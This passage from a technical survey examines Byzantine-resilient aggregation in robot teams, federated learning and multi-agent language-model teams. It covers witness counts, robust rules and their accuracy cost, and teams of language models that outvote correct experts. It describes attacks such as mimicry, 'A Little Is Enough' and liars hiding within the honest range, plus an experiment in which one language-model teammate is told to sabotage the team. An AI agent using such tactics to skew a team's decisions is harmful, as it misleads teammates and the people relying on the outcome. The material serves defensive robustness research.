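The trimmed mean can work well for a team with different views if each receiver applies it only to messages from senders who know about the quantity in question. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Observers for LTI Systems* (Mitra and Sundaram, 2018) presents a method that does this. An observer is an algorithm that estimates a system's state from measurements. In the paper, the state changes over time according to a known linear law, and every honest node has to learn the whole state even though each node measures only part of it.

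The nodes first rewrite the state as separate components that evolve independently. Components that die away by themselves need no witnesses, because any node can predict that they will go to zero. For each of the others, the method works as follows:

1. A node that can sense the component estimates it from its own measurements and ignores what its neighbours say about it.
2. A node that can't sense the component collects estimates of it from a chosen set of at least 2f + 1 neighbours.
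3. It takes a trimmed mean of these estimates, in which the weights need not be equal.
4. It uses the known law to predict the component's next value, and repeats the process.

The chosen neighbours either sense the component or have learned about it from nodes that do. The honest nodes are therefore all estimating the same value, as the trimmed mean requires. A witness also always keeps its own observation, unlike the two teammates who saw the beam but reported a clear aisle after repeated filtering.

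Mitra and Sundaram prove that when all components have different growth rates, at least 2f + 1 nodes must be able to sense each component that does not die away, whatever algorithm the nodes use.

The method also depends on how the network is connected. During setup, each node chooses which neighbours to use as sources. The nodes that can sense a component first announce this. Every other node waits for announcements from 2f + 1 different neighbours, records them as its sources, and then makes its own announcement. For this process to reach every node, each group of nodes that cannot sense the component must include at least one node with at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group, provided the liars follow the setup procedure. If they may also stay silent during setup, 3f + 1 outside neighbours are sufficient, since 2f + 1 announcements still arrive when f neighbours send nothing. A designer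 can check this property in polynomial time.

One example shows how a team can have enough witnesses and still fail. In a network of ten nodes, three nodes at one end can sense one component and three at the other end can sense another. All messages between the two ends pass through four nodes in the middle. Three witnesses should be enough if each honest node has at most one lying neighbour. But two of the four middle nodes can lie within that limit, and the nodes at the far end cannot tell which pair is honest. No deterministic algorithm can solve the problem on this network.

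*Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) reports that its algorithm brings mechanical systems into agreement if and only if the network has a related property, (2f + 1)-robustness.

*Fully Distributed Resilient State Estimation based on Distributed Median Solver* (Lee, Kim and Shim, 2020) requires much less of the network, which only has to be connected. For each component of the state, nodes whose sensors can observe it move their values towards their own estimates at a constant speed, however far away those estimates are. All nodes also move their values towards their neighbours' values. The team settles near the median of the estimates from the nodes that can observe the component. The remaining error is largest in sparsely connected networks. With eight nodes, its upper limit is about 14 times higher for a ring than for a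 network in which every node is connected to every other.

Lee and colleagues need only a connected network because their attacker corrupts only sensor readings, while the nodes that process and pass on the estimates remain honest. The lying teammates considered here can also send false estimates, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. The requirement for witnesses is the same, however. Under a technical condition on the system, Lee and colleagues show that the state can be recovered from any n − 2f groups of sensors only if at least 2f + 1 groups can observe each component.

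The indicator also resolves an ambiguity in the aisle reports. A teammate might send 40 m because it can see that there is no beam or because it can't see that part of the aisle. A median treats both as votes against the beam, so separating them in the message helps whichever rule the receiver applies.

### Counting the witnesses

A designer can turn these results into a check that needs no attacker and no trained policy:

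1. List the facts that the receiver must get right, such as whether there is an obstacle in each part of the aisle.
2. For each fact, in many recorded or simulated situations, count the teammates who could observe it or work it out.
3. Choose f, and find how often the count is at least 2f + 1.
4. Check that the witnesses' reports can reach the receiver without passing through a bottleneck that liars could control.

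The need for 2f + 1 witnesses is easiest to see with hazards, assuming that honest teammates never report one that isn't there. If a hazard has 2f + 1 witnesses, at least f + 1 of them are honest and will report it, while an invented hazard gets at most f reports. The receiver can therefore accept a hazard when at least f + 1 teammates report it. With only 2f witnesses, a real hazard may get just f honest reports, which look the same as f false reports of an invented one.

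In the aisle, f = 2 would require five witnesses, and the beam has only two. If the designer can justify f = 1, at least one of the two reports must be honest, so the beam is real. The median still returns 40 m, so it can discard a warning that the messages prove true. Even with f = 1, two witnesses are too few to guarantee such proof, because one of them could be the liar and stay silent.

Allouah and colleagues' limit on the share of liars gives the same count in a simple case. Suppose w of the n − f honest senders are witnesses with identical cost functions, and the others have no opinion, so their gradients are zero. Then B² = (n − f)/w − 1, and the condition f/n < 1/(2 + B²) simplifies to w > f, so the witnesses must outnumber the liars. With eight senders, two of them liars, the liars' share is one quarter. Two honest witnesses give a limit of exactly one quarter, so the condition fails.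 Three raise the limit to one third, and the condition holds.

Teams with varied views can fall far short of the required number of witnesses. Suppose each of eight teammates independently sees any given item with probability 0.3. The chance that nobody sees it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so if everyone is honest, the team as a whole knows about 94% of items. But with f = 2, an item needs five witnesses, and only about 6% of items have that many.

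The table shows how quickly coverage falls as f rises. It also includes the easier case in which faulty teammates go silent instead of lying. In that case, f + 1 witnesses are enough because at least one honest report will remain.

| f | Witnesses needed if faulty teammates go silent | Share of items covered | Witnesses needed if they lie | Share of items covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 94% | 1 | 94% |
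| 1 | 2 | 74% | 3 | 45% |
| 2 | 3 | 45% | 5 | 6% |
| 3 | 4 | 19% | 7 | 0.1% |

To cover 94% of items despite two liars, the team would need about 27 members with the same narrow views, or eight members who each see 80% of items. The second option largely removes the differences between views that made communication valuable.

Real teammates don't see things independently. Robots that stand close together tend to see the same items, so some items have many witnesses and others have none. The average number of witnesses per item can hide this, so a designer should look at the items with the fewest witnesses, especially those where a mistake is dangerous.

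Much of the practical work on redundancy deals with sensors that fail rather than teammates that lie, so it is easy to overestimate how well a design would cope with lies. Doostmohammadian and Pirani (2025), in *On the Design of Resilient Distributed Single Time-Scale Estimators*, design networks that can still estimate the whole state after losing up to a set number of sensors. *On the Redundant Distributed Observability of Mixed Traffic Transportation Systems* (2025) adds communication links to a network of connected automated vehicles that track human-driven ones, so that the network can still track every vehicle if a sensor or a link fails. A team that can tolerate the loss of two sensors may have only three members who can report some facts, and if two of them lie, they can outvote the honest one.

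This work offers an easier way to add redundancy than duplicating sensors. Doostmohammadian and Pirani call two sensors observationally equivalent if the team can lose either one, but not both, and still recover the state. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) recommends planning redundancy around this property, which it distinguishes from replication. For example, when two quantities influence each other, measuring either one over time can reveal both, so the extra sensor can go wherever it is easiest to install.

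*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues, 2020) describes one option for a team that can't reach 2f + 1, which is to make a few nodes immune to attack. In the paper's version of the filtering method, a node that can't sense a component needs only one such trusted neighbour instead of 2f + 1 ordinary ones. A receiver's own sensors can take the place of that neighbour if the receiver has reason to trust them.

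The other option is to use different kinds of hardware or software. If an attacker can break into only one kind, three neighbours of three different kinds are enough, since at least two must be honest. This works even if the attacker takes over every node of the kind it can break. The kinds must have no weakness in common, so three camera models that run the same software would count as one kind. Mitra and colleagues also prove that choosing which nodes to protect, or how to distribute the different kinds, is NP-complete on a limited budget. Designers of large networks will therefore probably have to settle for a good arrangement without knowing whether it is the best one.

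## Measuring what is lost when nobody attacks

A receiver that uses a median-type rule applies it at every step, even when nobody is lying. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the "robustness tax". In federated learning, many machines train one model without pooling their data. The paper argues that rules based on distance or rank discard honest machines whose data are unusual, which lowers accuracy even when there is no attacker. A designer can measure the same kind of loss in a team of agents before deploying the team.

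### What to compare

The basic experiment runs the same team on the same tasks with the robust rule, with plain averaging and with no communication at all. No attacker is present in any of these runs. Suppose a warehouse team makes 70 deliveries an hour with the median, 90 with averaging and 50 without communication. The share of communication's value that the median loses is then

(averaging − median) / (averaging − no communication) = (90 − 70) / (90 − 50) = 50%

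If the team made fewer than 50 deliveries with the median, it would do better not to communicate.

The designer should train each version of the team with the rule it will use, because a policy trained on averages may respond badly to medians. The robust rule should also use the value of f that the designer plans to deploy. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) found, in theory and in experiments, that a rule built to tolerate more adversarial participants can perform worse when there are fewer than it was built for, or none.

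Comparing team scores can still miss the problem. In the aisle with the fallen beam, the robot would have crashed with either the mean or the median, so both rules would have scored the same. The designer should therefore also count how often the team overrules a correct minority, which is easy in simulation because the true position of every obstacle is known.

That count can be expressed as a share of all decisions or as a share of the decisions in which a minority is right. Suppose a minority of senders is right in 60 of 1,000 decisions, and the receiver overrules it in 45 of them. The receiver makes this mistake in 4.5% of all decisions, which may seem acceptable, but it overrules 75% of correct minorities. The second figure is a better guide to how often the receiver will overrule a teammate who sees something the others cannot.

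### Voting over small groups of messages

The ablated message ensemble is a defence for teams of learning agents that moves the median from the messages to the actions they lead to. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, designed it for a receiver that gets n messages, of which an attacker may replace up to f with anything it likes. They assume that f is less than n/2 and that the attack begins only after training. The method works as follows:

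1. During training, the receiver picks k of its n messages at random at each step. It learns a policy that chooses an action from those k messages and its own history.
2. After deployment, the receiver forms every possible group of k messages and works out which action the policy would choose for each group.
3. If the actions are separate options, such as braking or driving on, it takes the one that most groups chose. If they are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the median of each coordinate of the action.

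This helps a team with varied sensors, because the messages don't have to be similar as long as the actions they lead to are. A camera's report of a beam and an air sensor's report of a gas leak look nothing alike, but both can lead the receiver to stop. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that the actions will be similar, writing that honest messages usually contain "overlapping information that may suggest similar decisions".

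Their guarantees depend on two conditions. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k messages from n. For separate options, the condition is

votes for the winning action > C(n, k) − C(n − f, k)

The right-hand side is the number of groups that contain at least one adversarial message. If the winning action has more votes than that, at least one group with only honest messages must have voted for it. The receiver can check this at every step.

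For continuous actions, the condition is

C(n − f, k) > ½ × C(n, k)

which means that more than half of the groups contain only honest messages. A designer can check it in advance, and k = 1 always satisfies it. Each coordinate of the chosen action then lies between values that honest groups recommended.

Sun and colleagues also prove guarantees about reward. With separate options, if both conditions hold at every step, the reward under attack is at least the lowest reward that the trained policy could earn from random groups of k honest messages. That lowest reward includes unlucky runs in which the policy never draws the message it needs. With continuous actions, the expected total reward under attack falls below the trained policy's reward without an attack by at most

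(ε_R + γ × V_max × ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions in the honest range, and ε_P similarly measures how differently those actions change the world. V_max is the largest total reward, in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The bound is useful when the honest range is narrow. Sun and colleagues give the example of honest groups that recommend driving at 40 and 50 mph, where 45 mph is also safe. They acknowledge that the range can contain unsafe actions in extreme cases. If some honest groups recommend passing a pillar on the left and others on the right, the median could send the robot into it.

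### How many votes a witness gets

In the earlier example, a receiver has eight messages and f = 2. With k = 2, there are 28 pairs of messages, and 15 of them include none from a liar. That is more than half, so the condition for continuous actions holds. It would fail with k = 3, because only 20 of the 56 groups of three include no message from a liar.

Suppose that all eight teammates are honest and only one can see the beam. Its report appears in seven pairs, one with each of the other teammates. If the receiver brakes whenever a pair mentions an obstacle, seven pairs vote to brake and 21 vote to drive on. With two witnesses, as in the original aisle, 13 pairs vote to brake and 15 to drive on, so the robot still hits the beam. A third witness would change the result to 18 to 10 in favour of braking.

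The ensemble is therefore better than a plain median for this purpose. A median of eight reports returns 5 m only when there are at least five witnesses, whereas voting over pairs needs three. Three is f + 1, one more report than two liars can produce by themselves.

With two witnesses, driving on gets 15 votes, all from pairs of honest but uninformed teammates. Two adversarial messages could affect only 13 votes, so the guarantee applies. The robot still crashes because the guarantee ensures only that some group of honest messages would recommend the chosen action.

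The same thing happens for other team sizes. The condition for continuous actions implies that any f senders appear in fewer than half of the groups, whether they are liars or witnesses. An honest minority of f or fewer therefore always loses a two-way vote about a fact that only it can report. With more than two options, a single witness could win with seven votes if the other 21 pairs split theirs among at least four actions, but seven votes are too few for the guarantee.

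The table shows how many groups a given sender, or a given pair of senders, can reach among eight messages.

| k | Groups | Groups containing one given sender | Groups containing at least one of two given senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 (13%) | 2 (25%) |
| 2 | 28 | 7 (25%) | 13 (46%) |
| 3 | 56 | 21 (38%) | 36 (64%) |
| 4 | 70 | 35 (50%) | 55 (79%) |
| 5 | 56 | 35 (63%) | 50 (89%) |

A single witness reaches a majority of groups only when k is 5 or more, and a single liar then does too. Raising k gives both more influence, so no value of k gives the witness an advantage over the liar.

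Sun and colleagues observed this trade-off in FoodCollector, a simulated game with nine agents. Each agent looks for food of its own colour with short-range sensors, shares what it sees and receives eight messages. Without an attacker, agents earned more reward with larger groups of messages because they could use more of their teammates' information, but relying on messages was riskier when two were false. The main tests used k = 2, with the same numbers of messages and liars as the aisle example.

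With one or two attackers, agents using the ensemble earned about as much as they did with none. Undefended agents sometimes earned less under attack than agents that never communicated, so the defence was worth having in that setting. In the second task, InventoryManager, ten distributors share the demand they observe from 300 buyers. All the buyers draw on one underlying pattern of demand, so the distributors' messages are noisy measurements of a shared quantity, and a median is a suitable way to combine them.

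This experiment does not separate two possible causes of k's effect on clean reward. The first is that with k = 2, the policy learns from only a quarter of its messages at each step, which would limit it even without a vote. The second is that the vote overrules groups that contain rare information. A designer can separate the two causes by also running the trained policy on one random group at a time.

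Sun and colleagues tested that version as a way to save computation, and it still did much better under attack than an undefended policy. It may also suit a lone witness better, because the witness's report has a one in four chance of appearing in each random pair. If the witness repeats the report for eight steps, the receiver has a 90% chance of using it at least once, whereas the full vote would overrule it every time. However, if there are two liars, the random pair includes at least one of them in 46% of steps.

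### Tasks in which each message is unique

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, tested the ensemble on teams whose members often hold information that nobody else has. They compared it with ADMAC, their own method, which weights each message by its estimated reliability. They also compared it with TarMAC, which uses attention and has no defence, and with adversarial training, in which agents practise against attacks.

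Each task had a team of five, so a receiver could hear from four teammates:

- In Food Collector, agents look for food that carries their own ID. An agent that finds someone else's food broadcasts its coordinates.
- In Predator Prey, agents with very short vision search a 10 × 10 grid for one stationary target.
- In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, so it has to guide its teammates there.

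Treasure Hunt is the hardest case for a consensus rule, because at the start exactly one agent knows each location. Communication also mattered most in Treasure Hunt, followed by Food Collector and then Predator Prey, judging by how much random noise in the messages slowed down the undefended team.

Yu and colleagues trained five models for each setting and measured how many steps the teams needed over 500 test episodes. The ensemble gave some protection against attacks, but it performed poorly enough without them to lower its overall results. They attribute this to its reliance on consensus, which keeps out a few malicious messages but also stops agents from getting "exclusive information". ADMAC had the best overall performance.

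The arithmetic supports their explanation. With four messages and one possible attacker, k = 2 fails the condition that Sun and colleagues use to choose k, because only three of the six pairs of messages exclude the attacker. That leaves k = 1, which gives a sole witness one vote in four. Yu and colleagues do not state which k they used, but even with k = 2, the witness would appear in only three of the six pairs and could at best tie a two-way vote.

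However, their comparison doesn't prove that exclusive information caused the loss, because the methods also differ in other ways. ADMAC even beat the undefended TarMAC in Predator Prey when nobody attacked, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the structure of its network. A more direct test would keep the ensemble and k fixed and vary how many teammates can see each target. If exclusive information is the cause, the loss should shrink as more teammates see the target. With eight messages and k = 2, it should drop sharply when a third teammate can see it.

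### Distributed training without attackers

Karimireddy and colleagues measured the loss and showed which information disappears by training a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, with no adversarial workers. They reported using 20 workers but listed 24 in their settings.

To make the data unequal, the experiment gave each digit about half as many images as the one before, so the most common digit had 500 times as many as the rarest. The images were sorted by digit and divided into equal consecutive blocks, one for each worker. About half of the workers therefore had only the most common digit, and about a quarter had only the second most common. One or two workers had all the images of the six rarest digits.

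The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs. The last rule, centred clipping, starts from a guess at the average and limits how far any one message can move the result away from that guess.

| Rule | Workers with similar data | Workers with unequal data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
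| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

When the workers had similar data, the median-type rules lost about one percentage point at most. With unequal data, the coordinate-wise median lost more than 18 points, the geometric median 16 and Krum nine. Krum's results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.75 points. Averaging did equally well in both cases, so the losses came from the robust rules rather than from the unequal data being too difficult to learn from.

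An accuracy of 80% is worse than it sounds, because the test images had the same unequal proportions as the training images. The two most common digits made up about 75% of the test, and the three most common about 87%. A network that recognised only those three could score 87% on this test, but would get about 30% on one with equal numbers of each digit. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the networks that scored below 90% had learned only the two or three most common digits.

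Centred clipping caused no measurable loss, so a robust rule doesn't always do worse when honest messages differ. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, however, argues that clipping and the geometric median never fully switch off, so they reduce the influence of unusual honest machines even without an attack. The clipping limit in the MNIST experiment was probably loose enough to leave most honest gradients nearly unchanged, and a tighter limit might have caused a larger loss.

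More recent work supports the explanation but gives less evidence of how large the loss is without attackers. *ByzFL* (2025), which presents a software framework for testing robust training, also warns that training can suffer when data are very unequal, because robust rules discard honest updates.

Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, trained models with between two and eight attackers present, so their results don't replicate the MNIST table. With two attackers, accuracy on the Purchase100 dataset under ordinary robust rules averaged 70.4% when workers' data were mildly unequal and 62.2% when they were very unequal. When the server first averaged each gradient with its nearest neighbours, accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 69.6%. This suggests that most of the eight-point loss came from how the server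 combined the gradients, rather than from unequal data making the task harder.

The same problem can arise in network security, where the rarest events may be the most important. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines machines that jointly learn to recognise attacks on computer networks while a server takes the coordinate-wise median of their updates. Only a few machines may have seen a rare type of attack, and their honest updates can resemble adversarial ones. The machines also add random noise to protect privacy, which makes honest and adversarial updates harder to tell apart. Detection of rare attacks remained fragile even after tuning for the level of privacy, but the median is not the only cause, since the noise also contributes.

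### Teams of language models

Language models can also work in teams, where a majority vote or a discussion takes the place of the median. The answer "B" is no closer to "A" than to "D", so the answers to a multiple-choice question have no median, only a most common choice. Messages between models can also include reasons. A teammate who reports 5 m cannot argue for that number when the team takes a median, but a model in the minority that explains why the answer is B may persuade the others. The others may also talk it out of a correct answer before the vote.

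Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams of four models that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In two of the tasks, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. One member received the reasoning behind an expert ranking, and the researchers measured how far the team's ranking was from the expert one.

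In the Moon task, the team's error was 79% higher than the error its expert made working alone. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, and the error was 82% higher. In the yacht task, the team's error was 56% higher when the team wasn't told who the expert was and 59% higher when it was. A third task hid facts about candidates in a student election so that the shared information alone pointed to the wrong choice. When one member had all the hidden facts, the team's error was 99% higher than that member's, or 74% higher if the others knew who the expert was.

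In the election task, the gap fell to 17% when the researchers divided the hidden facts among all the members and told the team who knew what. The standard error was 18 points, so that team may have matched its experts.

Pappu and colleagues then tested stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. All members saw the same question, so the "expert" was whichever model did best on it. The table compares several ways of using the team. The last column gives the score a team would get if it always picked a member with the correct answer when there was one.

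| Benchmark | Majority vote after separate reasoning | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

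The majority vote is the closest equivalent to a median, and it did worse than the best single model on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 14%, although for 47.5% of the questions at least one model could give the correct answer. The vote therefore seems to have missed an available correct answer on about a third of the questions. These teams used models from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores.

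The paper's best-known result is that teams fall short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. These figures are for teams that did not know who the expert was, although the abstract presents them as the loss when teams do know. They are also measured against the last column, an ideal that no single model achieves. Compared with the best single model, teams that didn't know the expert lost 10.5 points on MATH-500. On the other benchmarks they lost two points or fewer, which is within the noise for 100 questions. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

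Pappu and colleagues conclude that using expertise is the main difficulty and identifying the expert is a lesser one. The Moon and yacht tasks support this well, but the benchmarks support it only partly, because naming the expert raised scores on four of them.

Transcripts suggest why the ranking teams did badly. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and a teammate then proposed eighth place as a compromise. In the Moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while teams that deferred more to the expert did better. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. These correlations don't establish that compromise caused the errors.

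The researchers also compared teams of two, four and eight on the ranking tasks. On every task, larger teams fell further short of their expert, even when they knew who the expert was. A median behaves similarly if each additional teammate lacks the crucial information.

The same tendency may protect a team from sabotage. Pappu and colleagues suggest that discussion dilutes a saboteur's contribution in the same way as an expert's. When they gave one member the worst possible ranking for the Moon or yacht task and told it to harm the team's performance, the team's results barely changed.

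This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because the teams with a saboteur had no expert. To measure the trade-off, a researcher would have to put an expert and a saboteur in the same team and vary how readily the others compromise. The worst possible ranking is also an easy lie to resist, since it is as far as possible from the correct one.

### When an expert agent is outvoted

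Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, counted how often medical AI teams overrule a correct minority. They tested six systems across six datasets and 14,400 cases. In each system, several agents discuss a medical question, often in roles such as radiologist or surgeon. A separate language model checked the discussions for ten types of failure.

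In one case involving a brain scan, a radiology agent correctly saw that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. Two other agents read them as normal, and the system's final answer followed their two votes over the correct answer from an honest agent with the relevant specialty.

Such overruling occurred in 5.11% of cases. The rate was 3.75% when the systems first combined their agents' opinions, and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Several of the systems start another round only if the agents still disagree, so later rounds contain a larger share of disputed cases. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that discussion makes the problem worse.

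The 5.11% is also a share of all cases, including those in which nobody disagreed or the majority was right, so the share of correct minorities that the teams overruled must be higher. But the automated auditor reported too many failures. Three medical experts reviewed 200 of its positive findings, 20 for each type of failure, and rejected 48, about a quarter.

Giving specialists more weight would not be a simple solution. Zhu and colleagues found that in 28.76% of cases, a system accepted an answer because of an agent's role without checking it against the evidence. In one such case, two specialists agreed on a reading of a pelvic scan, but the system followed the agent labelled as a radiologist instead. A role label is also weak evidence of expertise, because in 43% of cases agents failed to use the specialist knowledge their role called for.

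### Different views and shared mistakes

The radiology agent resembles the teammate who sees the beam, but its disagreement has a different cause. The six robots that reported a clear aisle could not see the beam from where they stood. The medical agents were all working on the same case, and all the agents in a team ran on the same language model. The two that outvoted the radiology agent had misread evidence available to them.

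In the student election task, by contrast, the members had different facts, so it more closely resembles a team with observation heterogeneity. The benchmark questions are a third situation, in which every model sees the same question but has learned different things in training.

Whether agents make independent or shared mistakes matters when a designer wants to add more teammates. Suppose three agents each misread 20% of scans. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong in 10.4% of cases (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong in 20% of cases, however many agents take part. Copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes, so three of them should not be treated as independent.

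A designer can find out which problem a team has by giving every member the minority's evidence and repeating the decision. If the majority changes its answer, it lacked information, and the team needs more witnesses or a rule that lets a few of them override the majority. If the majority repeats its mistake, more witnesses of the same kind won't help, but a different model or an independent check of the evidence might.

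## Measuring the cover that honest differences give an attacker

The differences between honest messages also determine how much harm a liar on the team can do. In an earlier example, seven honest cars reported between 38 and 42 m, and whatever an eighth car sent, the median stayed between 39.5 and 40.5 m. Suppose instead that three of seven honest teammates can see a fallen beam and report 5 m, while the other four report 40 m. A lying eighth teammate can now move the median anywhere between 22.5 and 40 m. The rule and the number of liars are the same, but the range over which the liar can move the median has grown from 1 m to 17.5 m because the honest reports around the middle are further apart.

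### Choosing a threshold

Some defences accept only messages that lie within a set distance of a reference point. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Of seven honest teammates, five report 40 m, one reports a pallet at 25 m and one reports a beam at 5 m. An eighth teammate is adversarial, but the median is 40 m whatever it sends. The receiver averages all reports within a threshold distance of that median.

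| Threshold | Honest reports rejected | Largest error admitted | False reports accepted | Largest shift in the average from one false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2 of 7 | 10 m | 30 to 50 m | 1.7 m |
| 20 m | 1 of 7 | 20 m | 20 to 60 m | 3.2 m |
| 35 m | 0 of 7 | 35 m | 5 to 75 m | 5.3 m |

The receiver needs a threshold of 35 m to accept a true report of the beam, but it will then also accept an invented beam at 5 m or a false claim that the aisle is clear for 75 m. It could apply a stricter limit to long distances than to short ones, but a false report of 5 m would still look the same as a true one.

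In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in a simulation of ten oilfield sites that jointly train a detector of network attacks. The sites hold different kinds of traffic. Two servers compute a reference update from a small trusted dataset and reject any site's update that is too long relative to the reference or points in too different a direction.

| Longest update accepted, as a multiple of the reference | Honest updates rejected | Updates from atypical sites accepted |
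|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| 2.5 | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.6% |

They also prove that adversarial updates can move the average by at most f times the length limit, divided by the number of updates accepted. Suppose that three of the ten sites are adversarial and always pass the tests, and that the rejection rates in the table still hold. The three can then move the average by up to 0.65 times the length of the reference under the tightest limit, 0.80 under the middle one and 1.06 under the loosest. The tightest limit is less than half the loosest, but it reduces the attackers' influence by only about 40%, because rejecting more honest sites gives the attackers a larger share of the average.

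A designer can also choose a bad limit by looking only at the start of training. In the first six rounds of one attack-free run, no honest update was longer than 2.07 times the reference, so a limit of 2.5 would have seemed safe, but Aljumaily and colleagues chose 3.5.

*FedNIA* (2025), a method for filtering out poisoned models in federated learning, removes models whose suspicion score is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean. With one standard deviation, it wrongly removed many honest models, and with three it missed many more malicious ones, so it uses two by default.

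### False messages that look more typical than honest ones

A rule that selects the most consistent group of messages has no explicit threshold, but honest differences can distort its choice too. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rule that averages whichever n − f messages vary least among themselves. In the paper's construction, the honest senders form two equal groups, and the liars send messages close to those of one group.

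Suppose three honest teammates report 5 m, three report 40 m and three liars report 57.5 m. With f = 3, the rule selects the six reports with the smallest variance. The six honest reports have a variance of 306, while the 40 m and 57.5 m reports have a variance of 77. The rule therefore drops the three 5 m reports, which came from the teammates who saw the beam, and returns 48.75 m, which is further than any honest teammate reported.

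The liars could send any number up to just under 75 m and still displace the honest minority, because the two honest groups are 35 m apart and the liars can go almost that far beyond the group they join. If the honest groups had reported 39 and 41 m, the same trick would stop working at 43 m, and the result would stay below 42 m.

Liars can also hide inside the honest range. In an attack called "A Little Is Enough", they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest messages, and all send the same value slightly to one side of the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues tested it with an offset of about a quarter of a standard deviation. That offset is 2.6 m if six honest teammates report 10, 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40 m, but only 0.3 m if they report 38, 39, 40, 40, 41 and 42 m. Any threshold that accepts all the honest messages also accepts these false ones. One such message does little damage,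 but the damage adds up when the same bias is repeated at every training step.

### Copying an honest teammate

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, all the adversarial senders repeat the messages of the same honest sender. No single message looks false, because an honest teammate also sent it. But the copies make that teammate's view look more common than it is, and the median moves towards it.

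Suppose the six honest teammates report 10, 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40 m. Their mean and median are both 25 m. If two liars also report 40 m, the median of the eight reports rises to 31 m, while the mean rises only to 28.75 m. If the honest reports are instead 38, 39, 40, 40, 41 and 42 m and the liars both report 42 m, the median rises by only 0.5 m.

The effect can be much larger for long messages. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which each coordinate of an honest message is +1 or −1 at random. With 25 honest senders, the coordinate-wise median agrees with any given sender in 58% of coordinates. If five of the others copy that sender, it agrees in 92%.

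They tested the attack by training a network on the MNIST handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of them adversarial. Every digit was about equally common, unlike in their test without attackers. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Rule | Workers with similar data | Workers with dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |
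| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |

In the dissimilar case, the experiment again split the images by digit, so each digit had about two of the 20 honest workers. Five copies of one worker's message raised its digit's share of the messages from about two in 20 to seven in 25. Krum is especially vulnerable because it favours messages with close neighbours, and each copy has several neighbours at distance zero. Averaging lost little because five copies among 25 messages move the average only a fifth of the way from the honest mean to the copied message.

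The table does not show how much of the loss the attack caused, because the comparison has no attack-free run on the same data. A designer repeating the test should add one.

A receiver might try to detect the copies, since two honest machines will almost never compute exactly the same gradient. But it couldn't tell which message was the original, and an attacker could add a little noise to each copy. With simple messages such as distances, honest teammates often agree exactly, so duplicates don't prove copying. The attackers need to see the honest message before sending their own, which is easy if the team broadcasts its messages. Erbani and colleagues found that mimicry was often the most damaging attack they tested, even when the server first mixed messages to make them more alike.

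### Trimming each coordinate separately

A false message can do harm even when a trimmed mean removes it every time. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three honest agents and one adversarial agent. The state s is 0 or 1, equally often. Honest agent i earns a private reward of i − 4s, so the honest rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. The team wants to learn the average reward, which is 2 in state 0 and −2 in state 1.

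Each agent estimates this average as a + b × s, so the correct values are a = 2 and b = −4. At every step, each honest agent adjusts a and b slightly to fit its own latest reward and sends both numbers to the others. The adversarial agent always sends a = 5 and b = −10. Each honest agent then drops the highest and lowest values of a, averages the rest, and does the same for b.

Figura and colleagues report that the estimate for state 0 ends up above 3, the largest honest reward. Working through the updates shows that it settles at 3.5:

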